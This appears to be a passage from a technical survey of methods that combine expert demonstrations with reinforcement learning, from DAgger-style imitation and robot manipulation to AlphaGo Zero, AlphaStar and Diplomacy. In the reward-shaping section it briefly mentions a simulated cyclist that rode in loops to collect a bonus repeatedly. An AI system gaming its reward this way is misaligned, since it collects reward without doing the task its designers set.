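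Cheng and colleagues proved that when the learner switches from imitation to reinforcement learning, its policy is on average within a small margin of the expert, provided the learner can represent the expert well and the imitation problem meets certain mathematical conditions. Policy gradient steps then move the policy towards a local optimum. The result is nearly as good as starting reinforcement learning from the expert's own policy.

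The experiments used five simulated robot tasks, with partly trained neural networks as the experts. Pure imitation quickly caught up with the expert but failed to beat it. On the two-legged walker, imitation took about 15 rounds to match an expert that had needed 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. LOKI improved just as quickly at first, kept improving, and finally matched a learner that had started as an exact copy of the expert.

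THOR beat the expert on the pendulum and a simple reaching task, but on the hopper and both walkers it did worse than reinforcement learning without any expert. Cheng and colleagues blame the value function, which they had trained only on the expert's attempts, because it was unreliable in states that the expert never visited. LOKI avoids this problem by estimating values from the learner's own attempts.

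### Several experts

With more than one expert, the learner could evaluate each of them and improve on the best, but this can waste what the others know. Suppose the example has a second expert who also goes left at S and takes only 2 at L, but would take 10 at R. This expert earns 2 and the first earns 4, so the learner would choose to improve on the first, even though it needs the second expert's knowledge of what to do at R.

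Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, combine experts by taking the highest value any of them achieves from each state:

f(s) = max over k of Vₖ(s),

where Vₖ is the value under expert k. The learner picks the action that maximises R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′). In the example, f is 4 at L and 10 at R, so the learner goes right and earns 10. Simply following whichever expert has the highest value in the current state would earn 4, because the first expert looks better at S.

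This policy is at least as good as every expert from every state. The performance difference lemma still holds when f replaces the expert's value, even if no single policy has f as its value function. If the learner follows the best expert at s for one step, the expected reward plus the expected value of f at the next state is at least f(s). The learner's greedy choice is at least as good, so no term in the lemma's sum is negative.

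The practical algorithm, MAMBA, has to learn the value functions. The learner starts an attempt, and a randomly chosen expert takes over at a random step. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how far ahead the learner looks, from one step at λ = 0 to full reinforcement learning at λ = 1. On the cart and pole task with one expert, the learner beat the expert at λ = 0 but fell short of the best possible score. λ = 0.9 worked best, and λ = 0.5 was worse than either.

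Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal then gave MAMBA one, two, four or eight experts, adding them from best to worst. In the simpler tasks, learning improved as they added weaker experts. The benefit shrank in tasks with more complicated bodies, because the learner had to estimate more value functions from the same number of attempts. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) describes this need for data as a limitation of MAMBA. When MAMBA samples all the experts equally, it takes a long time to find the best one for a state. A successor called MAPS actively chooses which expert to consult. The 2023 paper's method, RPI, also lets the learner improve on its own policy when all the experts are poor.

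### The cost of queries and resets

Estimating Q-values takes many attempts at the task. In a task with 100 steps, DAgger can get 100 labels from one attempt, while AggreVaTe gets a single Q-value and needs the expert to control the rest of the attempt. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable and using AggreVaTe only to refine it.

Comparing actions fairly is also difficult because it means returning to the same state several times. A parser can do this easily by restoring a partly parsed sentence. LOLS relies on this, completing 120 parses for a sentence with 40 decisions and three options at each. A physical robot can't return to the middle of a fall. According to Cheng and colleagues' LOKI paper, a learner without such resets needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many rounds for AggreVaTe as for plain imitation, or 100 times as many when γ = 0.99.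 *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets and Linear Value Approximation* (2022) covers an easier case, where the learner can reset and the values are a weighted sum of known features.

Because of these demands, the expert is usually a program. This raises the question of why anyone would train a learner instead of using the program itself. Sun and colleagues mention planners that are too slow for actual use and experts that rely on information available only during training, such as the correct parse of a sentence. In one of their tests, the expert saw the full state of the two-link arm while the learner saw only the positions of its links. The learner still reached 92% of the expert's performance, and reinforcement learning made no progress. (People can also correct a robot during training, as the next section describes.)

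### Language models as experts

A large language model can serve as the expert for a smaller one, the student. The expert is always available and can continue from any text, but each query costs money. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train agents that fix software bugs. The student starts working on a bug, the expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and finishes, and unit tests check the result. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate the bug before the expert found and repaired it.

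The handover resembles the one in AggreVaTe, but Lauffer and colleagues use the reward differently. They discard attempts that fail the tests and train the student to copy the expert's actions in the ones that pass, which teaches it to recover from its own bad starts. They don't estimate how good the student's actions were, so the guarantee of one-step improvement doesn't apply.

The expert for a student with 32 billion parameters was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the student solved 31.2% before this training and 36.0% after training on 3,000 complete expert attempts. It solved 39.0% after training on 961 handed-over attempts and 961 complete ones, and 40.0% with additional complete attempts. The mixture seems to matter, since it worked better than either kind of data alone in early experiments.

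The results depended on how the training data was selected. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter student on its own part of each attempt, it solved only 31.8%, losing almost the entire gain. When they kept attempts in which the agent repeated itself, for example by rereading files, the student solved 36.4%. These attempts had passed the unit tests, so a correct final result didn't guarantee that the steps were worth copying.

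The student trained with this method did worse than its expert in the one case where the paper reports both scores. On the same evaluation, the student, with 7 billion parameters, scored 20.8%, and the expert, with 32 billion, scored 36.4%.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. At each turn, either the teacher or the student is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks over successive rounds. The teacher also labels every turn with the action it would have taken, and the student trains on those labels. This gives much more training data per attempt than a single handover, but the student is again trained to match the teacher's action, even when another action would have earned more reward.

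## How are demonstrations and rewards combined in robots and other control tasks?

Robot projects usually have a few dozen recorded demonstrations, and few have an expert that can finish thousands of attempts on request. The reward is usually simple but hard to earn, such as 1 point for driving a nail fully into a board. Researchers have used demonstrations in four parts of training: the learner's starting policy and loss, its store of past experience, its reward, and the states from which it starts its attempts. The choice affects how much practice the demonstrations save and whether the learner can surpass the expert.

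### The starting policy and the loss

In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 controllable joints to carry a ball to a target, hammer in a nail, open a latched door and turn a pen between its fingers. They collected 25 successful demonstrations of each task, mostly from a person wearing a sensor glove in virtual reality. The person couldn't feel the pen, so a program supplied the demonstrations for that task.

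Demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG) starts with behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ to maximise the sum of ln π(a | s) over all demonstrated states and actions. The cloned policies usually failed; in the hammer task, for example, the policy often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. Cloning still gave a useful starting point, because policy gradient methods explore by varying the current policy's actions.

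The learner then practises with the known reward. Let A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) be the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average. In round k, DAPG combines two sums:

g = Σ ∇ln π(a | s) A(s, a) + Σ ∇ln π(a | s) λ₀λ₁ᵏA_max.

The first sum runs over the learner's own attempts and is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second runs over the demonstrations and is cloning with a shrinking weight. ∇ln π(a | s) is the change in θ that raises the probability of action a fastest, and A_max is the largest advantage in the current practice data. Rajeswaran and colleagues set λ₀ = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.95, so the factor in front of A_max falls from 0.1 to about 0.008 after 50 rounds. Early on, the demonstrated actions are probably at least as good as the learner's, but later they could hold the learner back.

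Keeping the demonstrations in the loss helps because different parts of them become useful at different stages of training. For example, recorded hammer blows are of little use until the robot hand can hold the hammer.

The table shows how many hours of simulated robot time each method needed to reach 90% success. Rajeswaran and colleagues designed the shaped reward by hand to give credit for partial progress.

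| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | No demonstrations, shaped reward | No demonstrations, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammer the nail | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Open the door | 4.7 | 16.2 | never |
| Turn the pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

DAPG's main advantage here is speed. The learner with a shaped reward also reached 90% eventually, but DAPG was 3 to 29 times faster and didn't need the hand-designed reward. Its movements also looked more natural, and it handled balls of a different size or weight better. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used DAPG on real robot hands.

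### Imitating only where the expert is better

DAPG reduces imitation on a fixed schedule, whether or not the learner has caught up with the expert. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, introduced a rule that checks each demonstrated action separately, the Q-filter. Their learner has two neural networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates Q-values. The actor's imitation loss is

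L = Σ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))],

where aᵢ is the expert's action in state sᵢ, π(sᵢ) is the learner's, and the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore imitates the expert only where the critic rates the expert's action higher than its own.

Suppose the courier already turns onto the short road, which is worth 5 points, while the expert's turn is worth 3. The filter turns off imitation at that corner but keeps it on at another, where the courier would still turn into a dead end. Without the filter, the loss would keep training the courier to take the expert's detour. Nair and colleagues conclude that a plain cloning loss prevents the learner from improving significantly beyond the demonstrations.

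They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to stack up to six blocks, using 100 demonstrations from a person in virtual reality, some of which included dropped blocks. The table shows success rates in percent. The sparse reward was given only when all blocks were in place, while the step reward gave credit for each block. "Resets" means that some practice attempts started in the middle of a demonstration.

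| Blocks and reward | Q-filter | Q-filter with resets | Cloning only | Practice only | Cloning, then practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99 | 97 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 3, sparse | 99 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, sparse | 1 | 54 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 4, step | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, step | 49 | 50 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 6, step | 4 | 32 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

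The results for more blocks are less certain, because Nair and colleagues trained each method only twice for four and five blocks and once for six.

Cloning followed by practice was no better than cloning alone. Only the actor had learned from the demonstrations, so the critic's poor early estimates ruined the actor's policy almost immediately. DAPG calculates its updates from fresh attempts by the current policy, which may be why starting from a cloned policy worked for it.

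With four blocks, a learner without the imitation loss stacked one extra block and then stopped. Adding another could have knocked over the tower and lost the reward it already had, but with the imitation loss, the learner kept stacking.

The evidence for the filter itself is mixed. It sped up learning with three blocks but gave inconsistent results with more blocks. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), a version of the filter did worse in every test than gradually reducing the weight of imitation. The paper suggests that early errors by the critic may have switched off useful guidance, and that the filter may change too abruptly.

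### The replay buffer

Off-policy methods such as Q-learning keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. If the demonstrations include rewards, a designer can simply add them to the buffer. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, found that this was not enough by itself. Their method, DQfD, first trains only on the demonstrations, then practises while continuing to train on both kinds of data. It minimises

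J = J₁ + J₁₀ + J_E + 0.00001 · J_L2.

J₁ is the usual Q-learning error, (r + γQ′(s′, a*) − Q(s, a))², where a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state s′, and Q′ is an older copy of the network Q, used to keep the target steady. J₁₀ is the same error computed with the actual rewards of the next ten steps, so information about a reward reaches earlier states faster. J_L2 penalises large network weights to limit overfitting.

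J_E is the imitation loss:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the expert's action, and the margin m(a) is 0 for a_E and 0.8 for every other action. The loss is zero only if the expert's action scores at least 0.8 more than all the others. This keeps Q-learning from overvaluing actions that the demonstrations don't contain, as it can in offline learning.

When the expert is wrong, this loss pushes the courier towards the worse route. If the Q-value is 3 for the expert's detour and 5 for the short road, the loss is 5.8 − 3 = 2.8. Nair and colleagues warned that such a loss can make it impossible to improve on the expert. DQfD limits the problem by applying the loss only to demonstrated steps but computing the Q-learning errors on the learner's own experience too.

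Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games. A person played each game 3 to 12 times, producing 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. Over the first million steps of practice, DQfD did better than a similar learner without demonstrations in 41 games. On average, that learner needed 83 million steps to catch up.

Demonstrations gave DQfD a head start in nearly every game, but its final score beat the best demonstration in only 14 games, a third of the total. Cloning scored below the demonstrator in every game. In Hero, DQfD scored 105,929, compared with 23,038 for the best earlier learner.

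Hester and colleagues also scaled rewards differently. Earlier Atari learners had counted every reward above 1 as 1, so in the game Private Eye, 25,000 points counted the same as 10. DQfD used the logarithm of 1 plus the reward, which turns these into about 10.1 and 2.4. This brought the learner's goal closer to the human player's while keeping the numbers manageable for the network.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) removed both the training phase on demonstrations and the imitation loss. Their method, RLPD, takes half of each training batch from the recordings and half from the learner's own attempts. It trains several critics, typically ten, towards the target

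y = r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where a′ is an action from the current policy and the minimum is over one or two randomly chosen critics. Each critic minimises the average of (y − Q(s, a))² over the batch. (An optional extra term in the target rewards varied behaviour.) The policy then learns to maximise

average of Qᵢ(s, a) − α log π(a | s),

where the second term encourages it to keep trying different actions.

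RLPD also needs protection against inflated Q-values, so it uses layer normalisation to rescale the signals inside each critic. In a simplified form, the critic computes Q = w · relu(ψ), where ψ is the output of the last hidden layer, relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and w is a list of weights. If normalisation keeps the length of ψ at 1 or less, then |Q| ≤ ‖w‖ for every action, including actions absent from the recordings. This stops estimates from growing without limit but, unlike an imitation loss, doesn't pull the policy towards the expert.

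Ball and colleagues compared RLPD with the best earlier methods on 21 simulated tasks. RLPD matched or beat the earlier methods' final performance, by as much as 2.5 times when opening a door with a robot hand. In mazes, it needed less than a third of the practice they had used. The comparison doesn't show whether RLPD beat the people who gave the demonstrations.

In one test, Ball and colleagues used only the 22 human demonstrations from the robot hand's 500 recordings. RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the tasks. The share of recordings in each batch mattered less, and half was the best compromise. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a training phase to RLPD before practice begins, but still draws half of each batch from recordings.

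### Shaping the reward

Demonstrations can also provide extra rewards during practice. This is risky because a learner may find a way to collect these rewards without doing the task. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist that earned a bonus for riding towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus repeatedly.

Potential shaping avoids this by taking back the bonus when the learner moves away again. With the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from earlier, where Φ is called the potential, an attempt with H steps earns a discounted total of

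Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change the starting state, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced this method, also proves that any other added reward of this kind can change the best policy in some environment.

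Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, built the potential from demonstrations. For a state s and action a, it is

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−‖s − s_d‖² / 2σ),

where the maximum is over all recorded states s_d in which the expert took action a. The potential is 1 for a demonstrated action in exactly the recorded state and falls towards 0 as the states become less similar. σ controls how far a demonstration's influence reaches. The learner starts with these potentials as its Q-values and receives the shaping rewards γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) as it practises. An extension of the 1999 proof covers potentials that depend on actions, as long as the learner corrects for the potential when it compares actions.

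Brys and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a moving cart. A single demonstration of 128 steps made learning much faster, and even two well-chosen steps would have been enough to show what to do. With the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, shaping did worse than a method that first trained a classifier on the expert's actions. The demonstrator made 5% of its moves at random, and the classifier averaged out these mistakes, while shaping rewarded each one. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a single run by a mediocre player also made learning faster.

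Potential shaping can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, so the learner may reach a better policy within a limited amount of practice. *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning* uses a reward inferred by IRL as the potential. An error in that reward can slow the learner down, but doesn't change which policy is best. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has still used simpler added rewards, which lack this guarantee.

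### Rewarding resemblance to the expert

Another approach rewards the learner directly for behaving like the expert. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, call their method POfD. It aims to maximise

J(π) − λ · JS(ρ_π, ρ_E),

where ρ_π and ρ_E describe how often the learner and the expert visit each state and take each action there. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ.

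The divergence is hard to compute, so POfD trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two apart. Let D(s, a) be its estimate of the probability that a step came from the learner. Each training round has four parts:

1. The learner makes new attempts at the task.
2. The discriminator trains on steps from these attempts and from the demonstrations.
3. Each of the learner's steps receives the reward r(s, a) − λ log D(s, a).
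4. A policy gradient method updates the policy using these rewards.

The bonus is about 0.1λ when the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that a step came from the learner, and about 2.3λ when it assigns a 90% probability that the step came from the expert. The learner therefore gets useful feedback before it earns its first task reward. The demonstrations don't need to include rewards, unlike demonstrations stored in a replay buffer.

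In most of their tasks, Kang and colleagues gave the learner a single demonstration from a partly trained policy. The table shows average returns for four simulated bodies that had to move forward. The learner received a sparse reward during training, but the returns are calculated with the original dense reward.

| Body | Demonstration | Practice with dense reward | POfD with sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
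| One-legged hopper | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |

POfD ended far above the demonstrator in all four tasks. Its lead over practice with a dense reward is less convincing, since it exceeded the variation in POfD's own results only in the walker task. Two other methods that used demonstrations, one of which ignored the task reward, tended to settle near or below the level of the weak demonstration.

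Unlike potential shaping, the resemblance bonus can change which policy is best, because it doesn't cancel out over the route. The bonus changes as the discriminator learns, but suppose that at some point in training the courier's detour earns a total bonus of 3λ and the short road earns none. The detour is then worth 3 + 3λ and the short road 5, so the detour is better if λ is greater than 2/3. A perfect expert would not cause this problem, because the task reward and the bonus would favour the same behaviour.

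Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, analyse this problem and replace the penalty with a limit. Their learner maximises the task reward alone, subject to

difference between ρ_π and ρ_E ≤ d_k.

The demonstrations don't influence the policy while it stays within this limit. The limit grows by a fixed percentage after each update. At 1% per update, for example, it would double after about 70 updates. If the limit is wide enough to include the best policy, it doesn't change the solution. The designer still has to choose its starting size and growth rate.

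Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, use the task reward in a smaller role. Their learner imitates human drivers in a racing simulator from camera images, and a known reward penalises collisions and leaving the road. Its policy also takes a code c as input, which selects one of several driving styles. Leaving out a term for random variation in the actions, the objective is

min over π, max over D of E_π[log D] + E_E[log(1 − D)] − λ₀η(π) − λ₁L(c),

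where E_π and E_E are averages over the learner's and the expert's steps, and η(π) is the known reward. L(c) measures how well another network can recognise the code from the driving, so the learner has a reason to make the styles distinct.

Li and colleagues argue that it is hard to write a complete reward for good driving but easy to list some things a driver should avoid. Adding penalties for those things significantly increased the average distance the learned policy drove. The penalties can correct specific faults in the human demonstrations, but they give the learner no information about how to improve a drive that is already safe.

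### Starting from the expert's states

The methods described so far use the expert's actions. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) mainly uses the states the expert reached. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, cross a rope and jump over a skull to get the first key. A player that acts at random earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

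Their learner starts its first attempts near the end of a recorded game, from where it needs only a few actions to match the demonstration. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Many copies of the learner start from states near the current starting point τ and play with the current policy.
2. A standard policy gradient method updates the policy to earn a higher game score.
3. If at least 20% of the attempts score as much as the demonstration did from the same state onwards, τ moves back to an earlier moment.
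4. Training repeats until τ reaches the beginning of the game.

The policy uses the reinforcement learning method's loss unchanged. The demonstration's actions only prepare the network's memory before an attempt, and the learner doesn't train on them.

If a task requires N correct choices in a row between two options, a learner that starts from the beginning faces the same exponential search as with the combination lock. If it starts one step before the end and moves back after mastering each choice, the number of steps it needs grows only with N², to about 400 for N = 20. Salimans and Chen confirmed this difference in growth on a small test problem. (A later section describes a similar approach for language models, which start from part of an expert's solution.)

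In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner scored 74,500 points, about 4% more than the 71,500 in its only demonstration. It picked up more diamonds and used a key that reappeared after some time, which the demonstrators hadn't known about. DQfD had scored 4,740, and the best earlier method, which learned from YouTube videos, had scored 41,098. Expert players still score more than ten times as high as the demonstration.

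The policy was also fragile, and its average score fell to about 10,000 when the game repeated the previous action with 25% probability at each frame. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat it to see how reliable the result was. The method worked much worse on the games Gravitar and Pitfall.

Like LOLS, this method needs resets, so it is hard to use on a real robot. It can also distort learning, because the learner spends more time in late states than it would in normal use. This may be why resets helped with six blocks but hurt with three in Nair and colleagues' experiments.

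### Corrections on real robots and practice for driving

A person can add new demonstrations while a real robot practises. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system built on RLPD. A person first records some demonstrations, then watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. These corrections join the demonstrations in the replay buffer. The reward comes from a classifier that uses camera images to detect whether an attempt has succeeded.

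HIL-SERL learned tasks such as assembling parts and handing objects between two arms, mostly reaching nearly perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. On average, it succeeded about twice as often as imitation learning and completed tasks 1.8 times as fast. The demonstrations and corrections made practice short enough for a real robot, while the reward allowed the robot to do better than a policy trained only to imitate.

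In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence applied a similar combination to π*0.6, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which shows whether an action made more progress than expected. The robot model trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled "good" or "bad". When the robot is in use, the model receives the "good" label as an instruction. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

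Driving demonstrations are plentiful, but few of them show near-collisions. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving, combining a cloning loss with reinforcement learning in simulation. The reward was simple and penalised collisions and leaving the road. In the most difficult scenarios, the combination reduced failures by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. Imitation alone already did well in easy scenarios, which had many demonstrations.

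*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar combination in realistic three-dimensional reconstructions of recorded streets, where a car can practise dangerous situations safely. Its policy collided about a third as often as policies trained only by imitation. That comparison doesn't show that it drives better than the people who provided the demonstrations.

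## Can demonstrations hold a learner back?

An imitation loss can help a courier find its first customer but later pull it off the short road and back to the expert's detour. It is hard to judge from robot experiments how much this hurts the learner's performance, because projects differ in their rewards, demonstrations and learning methods. Games allow a cleaner test because the reward, winning, is known exactly, and a program can play millions of games against itself with or without first training on human games.

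### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go in March 2016. It had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules but no human games and started from random moves.

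AlphaGo Zero's neural network gives each move a probability p(a) and predicts the result v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a tree search uses the network to simulate 1,600 continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network does alone. Leaving out a penalty on large network weights, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the actual result and π(a) is the probability that the search gave to move a. The second term is the usual behaviour cloning loss, except that the expert is the program's own search, which gets better as the network does.

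After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, and it had won 60–0 online against top professionals.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only on human games. This network predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

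DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver concluded that the technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", as Scientific American reported. The experiments support this less directly than they appear to, partly because a better network design contributed to the 100–0 result. In a separate test, two design changes each added about 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). The network trained only on human moves never practised for reward, so its defeat shows the limits of cloning, not that starting from human moves harms later practice. The match against AlphaGo Master comes closest to testing whether it does, but AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features.

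Human games did give a head start. The human-trained network was stronger at first, and AlphaGo Zero was late to understand ladders, a type of capture that people learn early. But human games were clearly unnecessary for superhuman play. (The next section covers language models trained without expert solutions.)

### StarCraft needed human games

DeepMind's AlphaStar gave a different result in 2019. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a learner that has become good at fighting with ground units. To discover that aircraft are useful, it would have to construct the right buildings and then learn to fly well. Its first clumsy attempts would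 lose more games, so reinforcement learning would discourage them.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty kept its action probabilities close to those of the imitation policy. In some practice games, AlphaStar also earned extra rewards for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had made the first 20 buildings and units. In others it could choose its own strategy, as it did when it later played against people.

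The table shows Elo ratings from a simplified experiment with one map and one pair of opposing sides. A program that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with a KL penalty and human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human games, the learner did worse than the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418. Practice alone added only 84 points to the clone's rating. Adding a KL penalty, an imitation term that stayed throughout training, raised it by another 380. The experiment stopped after 10 billion steps, so a learner without human games might have caught up with more training. In the full system, cloning alone was rated above 84% of ranked human players, and the final AlphaStar was rated above 99.8%.

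Search probably explains much of the difference between the two games. AlphaGo Zero could use the rules of Go to look ahead and improve on its own moves from the start. AlphaStar had no model of StarCraft to search with, so it had to find good strategies by playing them out over thousands of decisions.

### Diplomacy and human partners

In Go and StarCraft, whatever one player wins, the other loses. For such games, suitable self-play methods converge to a strategy that doesn't lose on average to any opponent, if the game is balanced. This guarantee doesn't cover games that require cooperation. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and a player can rarely win without others' help. Players move at the same time and can use their units to support each other's moves. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to infer from the moves who wants to cooperate.

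*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned without human data and became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, however, one copy of DORA did no better than average against six programs trained on human data, and one program trained on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA. DORA had learned conventions that worked well among its own copies but differed from those of human players.

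Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, addressed this by keeping a program's search close to human play. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from a clone of human players, τ. It then repeatedly adjusts every player's policy π to increase

u(π) − λ KL(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is the player's expected score given what the others are doing. The program acts on the average of the policies it has computed for itself.

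This is the same kind of penalty as the one for practising close to a clone, but it applies to every player. Suppose people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking would raise the expected score by 0.05. The program attacks about 15% of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with λ = 0.01.

With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a search without the penalty and predicted human moves better. A little imitation therefore improved its score, even though the score was the only goal. Jacob and colleagues found that in chess and Go, adding a tree search to a clone made it much stronger and slightly better at predicting human moves, perhaps because people also plan ahead.

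Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used this kind of search during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. In its simulations, each player draws λ from a range of values, because some people stick to common moves more than others. Diplodocus itself plays with a low λ, so it mostly maximises its own score. The search assumes that the other players behave roughly like people and expect Diplodocus to do the same.

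Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, in which each game had one program and six people. The table shows average scores in percent, first in games among a varied group of programs and then in the tournament. An equal split among seven players would give each about 14%.

| Program | Use of human games | Against programs | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger KL penalty throughout training | 28 | 27 |
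| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker KL penalty throughout training | 29 | 26 |
| BRBot | Trained to play against clones | 18 | 23 |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15 | not tested |
| DORA | None | 13 | 13 |

Among the 43 players with at least five tournament games, Diplodocus-High ranked first by rating, Diplodocus-Low third and DORA 32nd. Each program played only 50 games against people, and the standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or that the tournament alone shows a difference between it and BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these standard errors.

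### What imitation costs and what it adds

A permanent imitation term can change which policy is best. With the KL penalty from the earlier courier example, the courier takes the detour more often than the short road if λ is above about 0.7, and more practice does not change this. AlphaStar's penalty creates the same kind of bias, but in the experiment above it clearly helped more than it hurt.

Imitation can also narrow exploration early in training, and this effect may outlast the imitation term. After 996 recordings of the same turn, the courier's clone tries each of the other three turns only once in 1,000 visits. If it gets lost on its first trip through the market square, it becomes even less likely to go that way again. By the time the penalty disappears, the courier may be so used to the detour that it hardly ever tries the alternative. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline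 Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) reports that adding a cloning term prevented a drop in performance at the start of practice, but could limit final performance by discouraging the learner from trying unfamiliar behaviour.

The human games that AlphaStar learned from widened its exploration instead, because they contained many strategies it was unlikely to find by itself. Whether demonstrations narrow or widen exploration depends on how varied they are and on how well the learner can explore without them.

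In Diplomacy, human games also contain information that self-play can't recover. The scoring rule is known, but the score a move earns depends on how the other players respond. Many sets of conventions are stable once everybody follows them, and the rules don't show which set people use. Language is the clearest example. As Bakhtin and colleagues point out, programs that invented a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

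### Fading the imitation term

The usual remedy for the first problem is to reduce the weight on imitation during training, as DAPG does on a fixed schedule. If the weight reaches zero, the learner ends up optimising only the known reward. Deciding when to reduce it is difficult, because the learner can lose useful behaviour if imitation ends too early.

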